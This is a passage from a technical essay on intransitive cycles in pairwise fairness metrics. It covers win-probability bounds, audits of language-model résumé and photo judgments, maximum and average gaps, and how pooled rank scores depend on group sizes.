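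The 0.236 limit on the plain pairwise gap does not apply to cycles in the xAUC disparity. The xAUC disparity splits each group into its positives and its negatives, so three groups supply six score distributions. The three disparities compare A's positives with B's negatives, B's negatives with C's positives, C's positives with A's negatives, and so on through all six distributions and back to the start. If the six distributions form a cycle in which every win probability is 0.707, the limit for six, each xAUC disparity is 0.414.

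### When two comparisons settle the third

Sometimes two strong results are enough to rule out a cycle. Trybuła (1965), in *On the paradox of n random variables*, proved that the win probabilities around a loop of independent draws never multiply to more than 1/4. So if A's win probability against B, multiplied by B's against C, is at least 1/2, then C's against A is at most 1/2:

$$W(A,B)\,W(B,C) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad W(C,A) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

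Group C can't close the cycle if the probability that A outscores B, multiplied by the probability that B outscores C, is at least one half. If A outscores B in 90% of pairs and B outscores C in 60%, the product is 0.54, so C isn't ahead of A. With 80% and 60%, the product is 0.48 and C could be ahead, though with a win probability of at most 0.52. The product is always at least one half when both probabilities are at least the square root of one half, about 0.707.

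Demler and Demler suggest comparing each win probability in clinical trial reports with three thresholds. In a three-group cycle, at least one win probability must be at or below 0.62. Two successive win probabilities above 0.71 rule out a three-group cycle. In a cycle of any length, at least one must be below 0.75. The same thresholds would work in a fairness audit, where they correspond to pairwise gaps of about 0.24, 0.41 and 0.50.

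### One gap can still be huge

The limits apply to the weakest link, and the strongest can be almost as strong as we like. Keep the design of the iron bars, but read the strengths as scores:

- In group X, 51% score 4 and 49% score 1.
- In group Y, 95% score 2 and 5% score 5.
- Everyone in group Z scores 3.

X is ahead of Z with a win probability of 0.51, Z is ahead of Y with 0.95, and Y is ahead of X with $1 - 0.51 \times 0.95 = 0.5155$. The corresponding signed gaps are 0.02, 0.90 and 0.031.

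If one link in a three-group cycle is very strong, at least one other must be weak. When the largest win probability is $v$, the smallest can't exceed $1/(1+v)$, which is 0.513 when $v$ is 0.95. $v$ can approach 1 but never reach it, because if every member of Z scored above every member of Y, no third group could form a cycle with them.

A cycle can therefore include a large gap between two groups. Members of Y rank below members of Z in 95% of pairs, which is a serious disparity regardless of how X scores. The cycle is more fragile than this disparity. If two in every hundred members of X dropped from a score of 4 to a score of 1, Z would be ahead of both other groups, ending the cycle, but the gap between Z and Y would still be 0.90.

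It would also be hasty to conclude that Y is the disadvantaged group, because nearly half of X scores 1, which is lower than any score in Y. Which group is worse off depends on whether it is worse to score 2 almost every time or to have an even chance of scoring 4 or 1, and counting pairs doesn't determine that.

### When each pair is compared on different people

All these limits assume that each group has the same members in every comparison. Many audits of search results and recommendations don't meet this assumption. Narasimhan and colleagues pair only candidates who appear under the same query, because ratings for different queries aren't comparable, and combine the pairs from all queries. A query contributes to the comparison of A with B only if members of both groups appear under it, so the members of A who are compared with B may be different people from those compared with C.

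The limits then disappear. Imagine a recruitment site that runs three searches, each returning two candidates:

| Search | Ranked first | Ranked second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Member of A (score 0.8) | Member of B (score 0.2) |
| 2 | Member of B (score 0.8) | Member of C (score 0.2) |
| 3 | Member of C (score 0.8) | Member of A (score 0.2) |

Within searches, A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, so every win probability and every signed gap in the cycle is 1. Yet each group has the same two scores overall, 0.8 and 0.2. If the auditor ignored the searches and compared everyone with everyone, every win probability would be one half and every gap would be zero.

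Both results have limits. An employer sees only one search at a time, so comparing a candidate from search 1 with a candidate from search 3 means comparing people who never compete. But although each group wins one search and loses one, whether any group is better off overall depends on how much the jobs are worth. If search 1 is for a much better-paid job than the others, the group that wins it has an overall advantage that the cycle alone does not show.

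Requiring all three groups to appear in every search helps only partly. Suppose three searches each return one member of each group, in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. These are Condorcet's ballots again, so each group is ahead of the next with a win probability of 2/3, which is above 0.618. The three win probabilities cannot all exceed 2/3 in this set-up, because a single ranking can satisfy at most two of A above B, B above C and C above A, so the probabilities add up to at most 2.

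Gaps can exceed even that limit when the groups appear in unequal numbers. Suppose the three orders stay the same, but the first search returns ten members of A, ten of B and one of C. The second returns ten of B, ten of C and one of A, and the third returns ten of C, ten of A and one of B. When the auditor pools all the pairs, 100 of the 120 pairs of A with B come from the first search, where A always wins. In total A wins 110 of the 120, or 92%, and B beats C and C beats A at the same rate.

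Queries often have no candidates from a group when that group is small. In one of the simulated datasets that Narasimhan and colleagues use, the smallest of three groups supplies 10% of candidates and each query has 11 candidates, so about 31% of queries should contain nobody from that group. This does little harm in the simulation because the candidates for every query are drawn from the same distributions. It could matter a lot on a real site, where one query might attract mostly experienced applicants and another mostly beginners.

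Matching can have the same effect. An auditor might compare A with B only among people with similar qualifications, then do the same for B with C and for C with A. The members of B matched with A may be mostly graduates, while those matched with C may be mostly school leavers. Similarly, in medicine, Demler and Demler mention that researchers who combine trials of different pairs of treatments attribute cycles to differences between the patients in those trials.

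Within-query measures often cover only two groups, so the question doesn't arise. In *Pairwise Fairness in Ranking as a Dissatisfaction Measure*, Fabris, Silvello and colleagues (2023) interpret such comparisons as a sign of how aggrieved people are likely to feel when a less relevant rival from another group ranks above them, and leave the extension to more groups for future work. If all six candidates in the three-search table were equally suitable, B could complain about A, C about B, and A about C.

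Auditors can therefore use the limits to check an audit. A three-group cycle with every win probability above 0.618 can't come from three fixed lists of scores, and sampling error can't explain it, because the limit holds for the sample itself. An auditor who finds such a cycle should look for comparisons that used different people, records that dropped out of some comparisons but not others, or scores that changed from one comparison to the next. A weaker cycle could come from either the shapes of the distributions or a difference in who was compared.

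### Choices between two candidates

Some audits have no scores. They present two candidates to a person or a language model and record the choice. A cycle in these choices can be of any strength. A manager might choose A over B for a better degree, B over C for more experience, and C over A for warmer references, and make the same three choices every time.

The order of the candidates can also create a cycle on its own. Suppose a model always picks the first candidate, and the auditor always lists A before B, B before C, and C before A. The auditor would find a cycle with win probabilities of 1, even though the model doesn't use group membership. Showing each pair in both orders would make every win probability one half.

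*Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that language models comparing résumés tend to favour the first candidate when both are strong and the second when both are weak. Llama 3 8B, for example, favoured the first candidate in the top two of four quality tiers and the second in the bottom two.

Forcing a choice can distort results in another way. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), an audit of résumés with cues to several ethnic and cultural backgrounds, seven of nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs when ties were allowed. When they had to choose, the models overwhelmingly picked the first candidate. They also preferred résumés with neutral content to those with cues to any background, which *Beyond the Name* attributes to how the text was filled in rather than to bias. One forced comparison gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which looked like severe discrimination, but the disparity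 disappeared when ties were allowed. A cycle that appears only when ties are forbidden may therefore be a result of the forced choice.

The simplest head-to-head audits can't contain a cycle because they have only two groups. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, for instance, tested 22 models on pairs of CVs with male and female names, and every model favoured the female names.

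In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten groups defined by race and gender. They edited the faces in 48 photographs to make ten versions of each scene, one for each group. They then asked models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro which of two versions showed the person who earned more, was better educated or seemed safer to approach. They tested all 45 pairs of groups in both orders and kept a result only if the model chose the same face both times.

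Many of the preferences were far stronger than 0.618. In Gemini's judgments of income, the win probabilities differed from one half by 0.434 on average, so the favoured group typically won about 93% of the time. Chen and colleagues report a win rate for each group and measures of how lopsided the choices were, but their main results don't include a count of cycles. The full table of pairwise results would show any cycles, which a single win rate per group can't, and with ten groups there are only 120 sets of three to check.

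In the published income judgments, Black women often lost to nearly every other group, and a group that loses to all the others can't be part of a cycle. Cycles seem more plausible in the safety judgments, where preferences were weaker overall and the order of the racial groups varied more. Filtering complicates the search for cycles because the photographs used to compare one pair of groups may differ from those used for another. It removed 19% of comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

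Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether a model's choices fit a single ranking, although not in a fairness audit, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from a set of 50 characters in the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas in which a runaway car must kill one person or another. They presented each pair in both orders and with four wordings. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

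Their test assumes that each character has a fixed score plus random noise drawn from the same distribution for everyone. The score distributions then differ only by a shift, so cycles are impossible. The assumption also implies that if the first character usually beats the second and the second usually beats the third, the first must beat the third with a probability at least as high as the larger of those two win probabilities. For all seven models, the choices violated this requirement by more than chance would explain, even within a fixed wording and order. Not every violation is a cycle, though. If the first beats the second with probability 0.8, the second beats the third with probability 0.7, and the first beats the third with probability 0.75, the requirement is violated but the three characters can still be ranked consistently.

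Chawla and colleagues explain the inconsistencies by supposing that a model switches between several consistent orders, much as an electorate contains voters with different rankings. This mixture often predicted choices in new pairs better than a single order did. Another possible explanation is that the characters' scores have differently shaped distributions, since independent draws from such distributions can also form cycles. The strength of a cycle could help to separate the two explanations, because the weakest preference in a three-way cycle can be at most 0.618 with independent scores and at most two thirds with a mixture of consistent orders.

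## Summarising many groups by the largest pairwise gap

Ten groups, as in Chen and colleagues' audit of edited photographs, give 45 pairwise results. That is too many for an auditor who wants to set a limit or compare two scoring systems. Cui and colleagues reduce them to one number by taking the largest. With $K$ groups there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and the *maximum pairwise gap* is

$$\Delta(A_1,\dots,A_K) = \max_{i<j}\,|G(A_i,A_j)|$$

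In the three-group example, the largest pairwise gap is 1/9, or about 0.111, between groups c and a. Cui and colleagues apply the same formula to the xAUC disparity.

### What a limit on the maximum guarantees

The maximum is zero only if every pair of groups is at parity, meaning neither group is ahead. A limit on the maximum also limits the gap in every pair, so if the maximum is 0.05, every win probability in the audit lies between 0.475 and 0.525.

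Two groups can be at parity and still have different scores. If everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.1 and the other half 0.9, each group wins half of the pairs and the gap is zero. In *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021) propose a stricter measure for continuous scores, the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between any two groups. This divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero only if the two are identical, but it doesn't show which group is ahead.

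Dividing the population more finely can't lower the maximum. If group M consists of two parts, $M_1$ and $M_2$, then M's signed gap against any group B is the size-weighted average of its parts' signed gaps against B, the property that Cuhadaroglu singled out. An average can't be further from zero than both of the numbers that go into it, so at least one part has a gap against B at least as large as M's own.

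Merging groups, however, can hide gaps completely. If the auditor combines a and b, the merged group has eight members, who form 24 pairs with the three members of c. Group a wins 4 of its pairs with c and loses 5, and b wins 8 and loses 7, so the merged group wins 12 and loses 12. The largest gap falls from 0.111 to zero. The other two mergers also give zero, because each group is one pair ahead of one rival and one pair behind the other.

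Ghosh and colleagues give a starker example with pass-or-fail decisions. Equal numbers of Black and white people pass, as do equal numbers of men and women. But every Black man and every white woman passes, while no Black woman or white man does. The largest pairwise gap is 0 if the auditor groups people by race alone or by sex alone, but 1 if the auditor uses all four combinations. Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018.

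The guarantee about splitting doesn't extend to the xAUC disparity. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In group B and in $M_1$, positives average 1 and negatives average −1, while in $M_2$ both average 0. The xAUC is 0.92 in both directions between $M_1$ and B, and 0.76 in both directions for the other two pairs, so all three disparities are zero. Suppose also that $M_1$ supplies 90% of M's positives but only 10% of its negatives. M's positives then outscore B's negatives in about 90% of pairs, but B's positives outscore M's negatives in only about 78%. M therefore has a disparity of 0.13 with B, which disappears when the auditor splits M into $M_1$ and $M_2$. The averaging argument fails because each part has a different weight among M's positives than among its negatives.

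Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, lists two alternatives to comparing all pairs, both of which need fewer comparisons. The auditor can compare each group with everyone else, or with one "regular" group that serves as the standard. In the three-group example, comparing each group with everyone else gives three gaps of zero, as the mergers showed. Using b as the standard gives two gaps of 1/15 and misses the larger gap between c and a. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes four ways to extend two-group measures to many groups. Two of them require a single privileged group, and no group in a cycle clearly fits that role.

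### When the largest gap is highest minus lowest

Most papers that take a maximum over several groups do so with a simpler kind of measure. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration*, break measures of bias into four choices: which groups to compare, what to measure in each, how to compare two results, and how to reduce the comparisons to one value. In most of the measures they list, the second choice gives each group a single number, such as a selection rate or an error rate. If $r_i$ is the number for group $i$, then

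$$\max_{i,j}|r_i - r_j| = \max_i r_i - \min_i r_i$$

The auditor only has to find the highest and lowest numbers, and the groups with those numbers are the best and worst off on that measure.

Several recent papers use this version:

- Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Towards Fairness and Privacy*, take the largest difference in the share of each group with a favourable outcome. One of their datasets, from a bank, has twelve occupational categories. These form 66 pairs, but twelve rates are enough to find the maximum.
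- *FairREAD* (2024), on the classification of medical images, uses the largest difference between the AUCs of any two groups, each calculated within the group.
- Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, subtract the lowest group's average benefit from the highest group's.

Valdrighi and colleagues study decisions such as loans, where the lender sees whether people repay only if it approves them and has to predict the outcome for everyone else. With two groups, they can write the observed disparity exactly as the true disparity plus or minus a term for prediction error, for two of their three fairness measures. With more groups, they get only a mathematical inequality, because the groups that look best and worst off in the predicted data may not be the groups that are actually best and worst off.

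For win probabilities, the maximum pairwise gap generally isn't the difference between the highest and lowest group scores on some scale. If each signed gap were a difference between two groups' scores, the signed gaps around any loop would add up to zero, because each score would be added once and subtracted once. In the three-group example, the signed gaps of a over b, b over c, and c over a add up to 1/15 + 1/15 + 1/9, or about 0.244. Yes-or-no decisions are an exception, because each signed gap is exactly the difference between two selection rates.

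The pair with the largest gap therefore need not contain the best-off or the worst-off group. In the example, the pair is c and a, but c is behind b, and a is ahead of b. The same can happen without a cycle. Take four groups:

- 60% of W score 4 and 40% score 1.
- Everyone in X scores 3.
- Everyone in Y scores 2.
- 40% of Z score 4 and 60% score 1.

W is ahead of each of the other three groups by 0.20, and Z is behind each of the other three by 0.20. Every member of X outscores every member of Y, a gap of 1. The groups therefore have a consistent order of W, X, Y, Z, but the largest gap is between the two in the middle. If "advantaged" means being ahead of the other groups, an auditor who took X for the most advantaged group and Y for the least would be wrong about both.

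Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, use a maximum that includes comparisons between groups. They calculate the AUC for every combination of one group's positives with one group's negatives, so three groups give three within-group AUCs and six cross-group ones. Their measure is the largest difference between any of these AUCs and the AUC for the whole population. Any two of these AUCs can differ by at most twice this measure, so a limit on it also limits every xAUC disparity. In the COMPAS results, the two xAUCs were 0.604 and 0.813, so at least one is more than 0.10 from the overall AUC.

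The reverse doesn't hold. *Minimax AUC Fairness* (2022) gives an example in which a qualified woman ranks above an unqualified woman 80% of the time but above an unqualified man only 60% of the time, and the same figures apply with the sexes swapped. The xAUC disparity is zero because both groups do equally badly in cross-group comparisons. If the overall AUC is 0.70, halfway between the two figures, Wu and colleagues' measure is 0.10.

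### The same gaps with and without a cycle

The maximum pairwise gap also omits the direction of each gap, so it can't show whether the groups form a cycle. Suppose b's second and third members scored 0.65 and 0.685 instead of 0.6 and 0.7, so that b's scores were 0.5, 0.65, 0.685, 0.8 and 0.9. Group c would then beat b by eight pairs to seven, b would beat a by the same margin, and c would still beat a by five pairs to four. The groups would rank c, b, a, with no cycle.

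| Comparison | Original scores | Changed scores | Size of gap in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a ahead | b ahead | 1/15 |
| b and c | b ahead | c ahead | 1/15 |
| c and a | c ahead | c ahead | 1/9 |

The three gaps have the same sizes in both cases, so nothing calculated from the sizes alone, including their maximum, average, sum or spread, distinguishes the cycle from the ranking. Reporting which group is ahead in the widest pair doesn't help either, since c leads a by 1/9 in both cases.

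The sizes of the gaps can sometimes rule out a cycle. Three groups can't form one if all their gaps exceed 0.236, provided that every comparison uses the same people. But to confirm a cycle, an auditor has to keep the signs. That means publishing three signed gaps for three groups and 45 for ten, which seems few enough to fit in an appendix table.

### Averages, ratios and worst cases

The most obvious alternative to the maximum gap is the average gap, which Duong and Conrad define as the sum of the gaps over all pairs of groups divided by $K(K-1)/2$. Žliobaitė mentions weighting by group size, for example by weighting each gap by the number of pairs of people with one person from each group. Auditors can also use the lowest win probability in any comparison, or the lowest ratio between the two win probabilities in a comparison. The table gives all five measures for the three-group example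 and for groups W, X, Y and Z, assuming that W and Z each make up 45% of the population and X and Y 5% each.

| Summary | a, b and c | W, X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 0.111 | 1.00 |
| Average gap | 0.081 | 0.33 |
| Average gap, weighted by pairs of people | 0.077 | 0.21 |
| Lowest win probability | 0.444 | 0 |
| Lowest ratio of win probabilities | 0.80 | 0 |

The last two rows contain no more information than the first. If the largest gap is $g$, the lowest win probability is $(1-g)/2$ and the lowest ratio is $(1-g)/(1+g)$.

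The ratio and the difference measure gaps in selection rates differently. Approval rates of 1% and 2% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 50% and 51%, but the ratios are 0.50 and 0.98. A ratio therefore seems more informative when few people get the benefit. Ghosh and colleagues take the lowest ratio over all pairs of groups, partly to match the American "four-fifths rule", under which one group's pass rate should be at least 80% of another's. The ratio of 0.80 in the table exactly meets that threshold, but the rule applies to pass rates, not win probabilities.

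The argument for using the largest gap instead of the average is that fair treatment of some pairs doesn't make up for unfair treatment of another. Every member of Y ranks below every member of X, and the near equality of W and Z doesn't help Y. Weighting the average by group size obscures such a gap even more, since the complete separation of two small groups raises the weighted average only from 0.20 to 0.21.

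The average gap also depends on how finely the auditor divides people into groups. Suppose two groups have a gap of 0.20, and the auditor splits one of them into two halves with identical scores. The three gaps are now 0.20, 0.20 and 0, so the average falls to 0.13 although nobody's score has changed. The maximum stays at 0.20. An organisation could therefore make its average look better by adding categories.

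Žliobaitė recommends reporting the maximum, based on personal conversations with legal experts, and Duong and Conrad repeat the recommendation. This support is weak because the survey doesn't include the experts' reasons. The arguments about compensation and splitting seem to support the same advice better.

The maximum leaves out a lot of data. Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants in nine groups and 30% in a tenth. The maximum gap is 0.20 and the average over all pairs is 0.04. If the lender approves 50% in five groups and 30% in the other five, the maximum is unchanged, but the average rises to 0.11. Most people would want to know which of these is happening, and whether a lender had moved from one to the other.

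The maximum can also depend on very few people. In the three-group example, it uses only the six scores in a and c, so b's five scores could change a good deal without affecting it. When groups are small, the maximum tends to overstate the true gap, but Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in every summary they tested, including one that averages each group's deviation.

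One compromise keeps the maximum but gives small groups less weight. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, as *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) describes. If the gap is the distance from the overall selection rate, a group that is 1% of the population and is selected at a rate 50 percentage points below the overall one counts for 0.005. A group that is 40% of the population, with a rate 2 points below, counts for 0.008, so the auditor would report the milder problem. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) adds that with very many groups, the relatively large ones determine the weighted figure even if each is a tiny part of the population. It proposes limiting the share of people who belong to groups with a gap above a chosen size. This makes the trade-off explicit, but a small enough minority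 can still fall entirely within the permitted share.

Duong and Conrad compare minimising the sum of the gaps to utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, and minimising the largest gap to John Rawls's view that the least well-off should have priority. The comparison with Rawls is loose for most measures, because an organisation can shrink a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) therefore suggests minimising the highest error rate of any group instead of equalising the rates.

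Levelling down is a risk with AUCs. Wu and colleagues point out that a useless score, with an AUC of 0.5 in every comparison, satisfies their fairness condition perfectly, so they also maximise the overall AUC. *Minimax AUC Fairness* proposes raising the lowest of the within-group and cross-group AUCs. In the COMPAS results, that would be the 0.604 for Black defendants who did not reoffend.

Win probabilities don't allow levelling down, since whatever one group in a pair loses the other gains. Shrinking the largest gap is therefore the same as raising the lowest win probability. This resembles Rawls's priority for the least well-off group, but it protects only the losing side of one comparison. In the three-group example that side is a, but every group is behind one rival and ahead of the other, so pairwise comparisons don't identify a least well-off group.

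## Replacing pairwise comparisons with one number per group

An auditor can always get a ranking by giving each group one number and sorting the groups by it. Several fairness measures do this by comparing every group with the same mixed population instead of with each other group separately. The resulting ranking can't contain a cycle, but it can depend on the groups' sizes and on which groups the auditor includes.

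### What a guaranteed ranking requires

Comparing one number per group, such as the mean score, can't produce a cycle, because numbers can always be put in order. Lumley and Gillen (2015) prove in *Characterising transitive two-sample tests* that, under mild conditions, any statistical test that compares two groups and is always transitive must compare one number per group, and that number must depend only on the group's own scores.

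Lumley outlines the proof in *Why there's no such thing as an ordinal test*. Two score distributions belong to the same class if the test reports a difference between them no more often than its false alarm rate. If the test is transitive, these classes fall in a single order from lowest to highest. The proof then assigns the classes real numbers that increase along this order, and these are the numbers the test compares. The economist Gérard Debreu had already studied the same problem for preferences, asking when a numerical utility can represent a consistent set of them.

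The labelling step occasionally fails. The blog post *A transitive test is a test for a univariate parameter* describes a test that compares the lower quartiles of two groups and uses the upper quartiles only to break ties. This test is transitive, but labelling each group with a single number can't reproduce it. Each possible lower quartile would need its own interval of labels to fit all the upper quartiles that could go with it, and the number line doesn't have room for that many separate intervals. The other known exceptions are much stranger, and a continuity condition, together with some technical conditions, rules them all out.

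The theorem covers every possible score distribution, not just the groups in one audit. If three groups happen to rank a, b, c, an auditor can label them 3, 2 and 1 without the theorem, but those labels come from comparing the groups with one another, and a fourth group might not fit anywhere among them. To guarantee a ranking in advance, the auditor has to give each group a number that depends only on that group's own scores.

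Choosing which number to use requires a judgement about what matters. One of Lumley's examples is preventive medicine, such as inhaled steroids for asthma. It raises the median medical cost because most patients pay for a treatment they would have managed without, but it lowers the mean cost because it prevents a few very expensive complications. An insurer who pays the whole bill should look at the mean, while a typical patient may care more about the median.

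Ranked categories involve the same kind of judgement. One of Lumley's slides scores self-rated health as 96 for excellent, 93 for very good, 76 for good, 35 for fair and 19 for poor, with 0 for death. This makes a fall from good to fair almost fourteen times as bad as a fall from excellent to very good. People could reasonably dispute these scores, but a rank test leaves the same trade-off implicit rather than avoiding it.

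### Comparing each group with the whole population

A *pooled comparison* keeps the counting of pairs but gives every group the same opponents. If $w_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the pool, then group A's pooled score is

$$P(A) = \sum_g w_g\,W(A,g)$$

where the sum includes A itself, with $W(A,A) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. This is A's selection rate averaged over thresholds drawn from the whole pool. All the groups face the same thresholds, so the scores from one audit can't form a cycle.

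PRF is a pooled comparison of each group's positives with all the negatives. Kallus and Zhou call the same quantity a balanced xAUC and pair it with a version that compares each group's negatives with all the positives.

Narasimhan and colleagues extend the idea to outcomes with more than two values, such as star ratings. For each group, they take all pairs in which the better-rated candidate belongs to that group, whatever group the other candidate belongs to, and measure how often the score ranks the better-rated candidate higher. Their marginal criterion requires this rate to be the same for every group. They offer it as a looser alternative to equalising every pairwise accuracy, because some of those accuracies may rest on too little data to be statistically meaningful and equalising them all may be impossible. Ten groups have 100 pairwise accuracies, counting those within groups, while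 the marginal criterion needs only ten numbers.

*MANI-Rank* (Cachel, Rundensteiner and Harrison, 2022) uses a slightly different pool, which leaves out the group being scored. In its example, a committee merges its members' rankings of scholarship applicants into one list and wants to treat every race, gender and combination of the two fairly. A group's score is the share of pairs, each made up of one member and one outsider, in which the member ranks higher. A score of one half counts as fair, and the largest difference between two groups' scores summarises the whole attribute.

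In the three-group example, all of these measures report perfect parity. Rank the eleven scores together from 1 (lowest) to 11 (highest):

| Group | Ranks | Mean rank | Pairs won against outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3, 7, 8 | 6 | 12 of 24 |
| b | 1, 2, 6, 10, 11 | 6 | 15 of 30 |
| c | 4, 5, 9 | 6 | 12 of 24 |

A group's pooled score is its mean rank minus one half, divided by the number of people. This is 5.5/11, or one half, for every group. The scores from *MANI-Rank* are also one half, but the pairwise gaps are still 1/15, 1/15 and 1/9.

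The measures that use outcomes also miss the cycle. In the version of the example with one positive and one negative at each score, and with every positive's score raised by 0.001, PRF is 6/11 for each of the three groups. The PRF disparities are therefore all zero and the marginal criterion holds exactly, but the xAUC disparities still form the same cycle.

The parity comes from the same cancellation that hid the gaps when two groups were merged. In any three-group cycle, it occurs only when each group's share of the pool is proportional to the gap between the other two. Here, the gaps between b and c, c and a, and a and b are in the ratio 3:5:3, as are the sizes of a, b and c. Real data would rarely match exactly, but three groups of equal size come close whenever their gaps are similar. If each group won 60% of pairs against the next, their pooled scores would all be one half.

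Leaving a group out of its own pool, as *MANI-Rank* does, can also give different group scores to two groups with the same distribution of individual scores if the groups differ in size. Suppose that group A has 10 members, B has 80 and C has 10. A and B have the same distribution, and everyone in C scores lower than everyone in A and B. Most people outside A belong to B, so A's group score is $(80 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 10)/90$, or 0.56. Half of the people outside B belong to C, so B's group score is 0.75. When the pool includes everyone, both groups score 0.55. Cachel and colleagues say that their scores make groups of different sizes comparable, which seems true only when every group score is one half.

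### Changing the weights

Group b supplies five of the eleven people in the pool, so it has more influence on everyone's rank than a or c. Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues (2018), in *Ranks and Pseudo-Ranks*, object to this kind of influence and propose *pseudo-ranks*, which give every group the same total weight. A pseudo-rank counts the people with lower scores, as an ordinary rank does, but gives less weight to each member of a large group. In the example, each member of a or c counts as 1.22 people and each member of b as 0.73.

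The mean pseudo-ranks are 5.92 for a, 6 for b and 6.08 for c. The corresponding pooled scores are 0.493, 0.500 and 0.507, so the exact tie becomes the ranking c, b, a.

Brunner and colleagues show how much group sizes can matter with three dice. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 7/12. Here are the pooled scores for three populations in which the dice appear in different proportions:

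| Share of each die in the pool | First | Second | Third | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | all level |
| 2/3, 1/12, 1/4 | 0.486 | 0.465 | 0.549 | third, first, second |
| 1/4, 2/3, 1/12 | 0.549 | 0.486 | 0.465 | first, second, third |

If the dice were protected groups and the three populations were cities, a lender could use the same score in every city, with each group's score distribution unchanged from city to city, and still get a different ranking of the groups in each. The Kruskal–Wallis test, a standard test for differences in mean rank among several groups, would almost certainly find a difference in the last two cities if the samples were large enough, but would usually find none in the first.

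Unequal group sizes can distort rank tests even when there is no cycle. Brunner and colleagues simulated four normally distributed groups defined by two factors, with means of 10, 9, 9 and 8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Each factor changes the mean by 1 whatever the other factor is, so the two don't interact. With 25 observations in each group, a rank test for interaction gave a p-value of 0.95, no sign of an interaction. With groups of 10, 20, 20 and 50, the p-value was 0.0065, which most researchers would take as strong evidence of one. Using pseudo-ranks for the unequal groups raised the p-value to 0.78. An audit of race and sex that relied on ordinary ranks could report a special disadvantage for one combination merely because the groups had different sizes.

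Pseudo-ranks remove the effect of group size, but they make the definition of a group more important. Suppose an auditor splits one group into two halves, such as younger and older members, and both halves have the same distribution of scores. The original group now has half of the total weight instead of a third:

| Groups in the audit | a | b | c | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.507 | c, b, a |
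| a split in two | 0.494 | 0.492 | 0.519 | c, a, b |
| b split in two | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.497 | a, b, c |
| c split in two | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.506 | b, c, a |

Any of the three groups can come first, even though nobody's score changes. In each of the last three rows, the group that comes first is the one ahead of the group the auditor split. An auditor who wanted a particular result could choose the categories to produce it.

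The choice of weights depends on the purpose. Counting people equally seems right when everyone competes for the same loans or places, because it reflects the opponents that members of each group face. Counting groups equally is better for comparing cities or years with different populations, provided the list of groups stays fixed.

### Adding or removing a group

A pooled score also depends on which groups are in the pool. In his 2023 blog post *When is population mean rank a thing?*, Lumley uses Efron's four dice to show that adding groups can reverse the order of two others. He simulated 100 rolls of each die. One die had a higher mean rank than another when he ranked them alone or with either one of the remaining two, but a lower mean rank when he ranked all four together.

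The simulation is weak evidence, because the code leaves a face off the first die and the reversed difference could easily be due to chance. An exact calculation with complete dice, giving each die equal weight, confirms the reversal:

| Dice in the pool | First die | Second die |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| First, second and third | 0.537 | 0.500 |
| First, second and fourth | 0.500 | 0.444 |
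| All four | 0.486 | 0.500 |

Lumley then gets the same effect from three normal distributions, which can't form a cycle. Group A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Each group has 100 members. B is ahead of A because its mean is higher, and it also has the higher pooled score when the pool contains only those two groups.

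Adding 300 people in group C, whose scores cluster tightly around −1, reverses the pooled order of A and B. B has the higher mean, but its scores are more spread out, so a larger share of its members fall below −1. A member of A outscores a member of C about 84% of the time, compared with 80% for a member of B. The pooled scores become 0.693 for A and 0.689 for B. The pairwise comparisons had no cycle, since B was ahead of A and both were ahead of C, so pooling only introduced a disagreement with them.

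When groups are ranked by mean or median, two groups keep the same order whichever other groups are in the audit, because each group's mean or median depends only on its own scores. A pooled score is also transitive within one audit, but it depends on the other groups' scores, so two groups can change order from one audit to the next. Lumley and Gillen's theorem explains this difference.

A group that is ahead of every other group in pairwise comparisons may still not have the highest pooled score. Among groups W, X, Y and Z, suppose W is ahead of each of the others, but X is completely separated from Y. With equal group weights, that separation raises X's pooled score to 0.625, above W's 0.575. In *Symmetry of Nonparametric Statistical Tests on Three Samples*, Bargagliotti and Saari report a more extreme result, which Deanna Haunsperger proved in 1992. The group with the highest mean rank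 can lose its pairwise comparisons with every other group except the one ranked last.

The pooled comparison can rank a dominant group second or third, but never below a group that is behind every other group. This is because the dominant group's pooled score is always above one half, and the other group's is always below it.

Bargagliotti and Saari explain these conflicts by turning the scores into votes. Take one member of each group, and treat the order of their scores as a ballot. The three-group example gives 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 ballots:

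| Order, highest first | Ballots |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4 |
| b, c, a | 12 |
| c, a, b | 12 |
| a, c, b | 8 |
| b, a, c | 8 |
| c, b, a | 1 |

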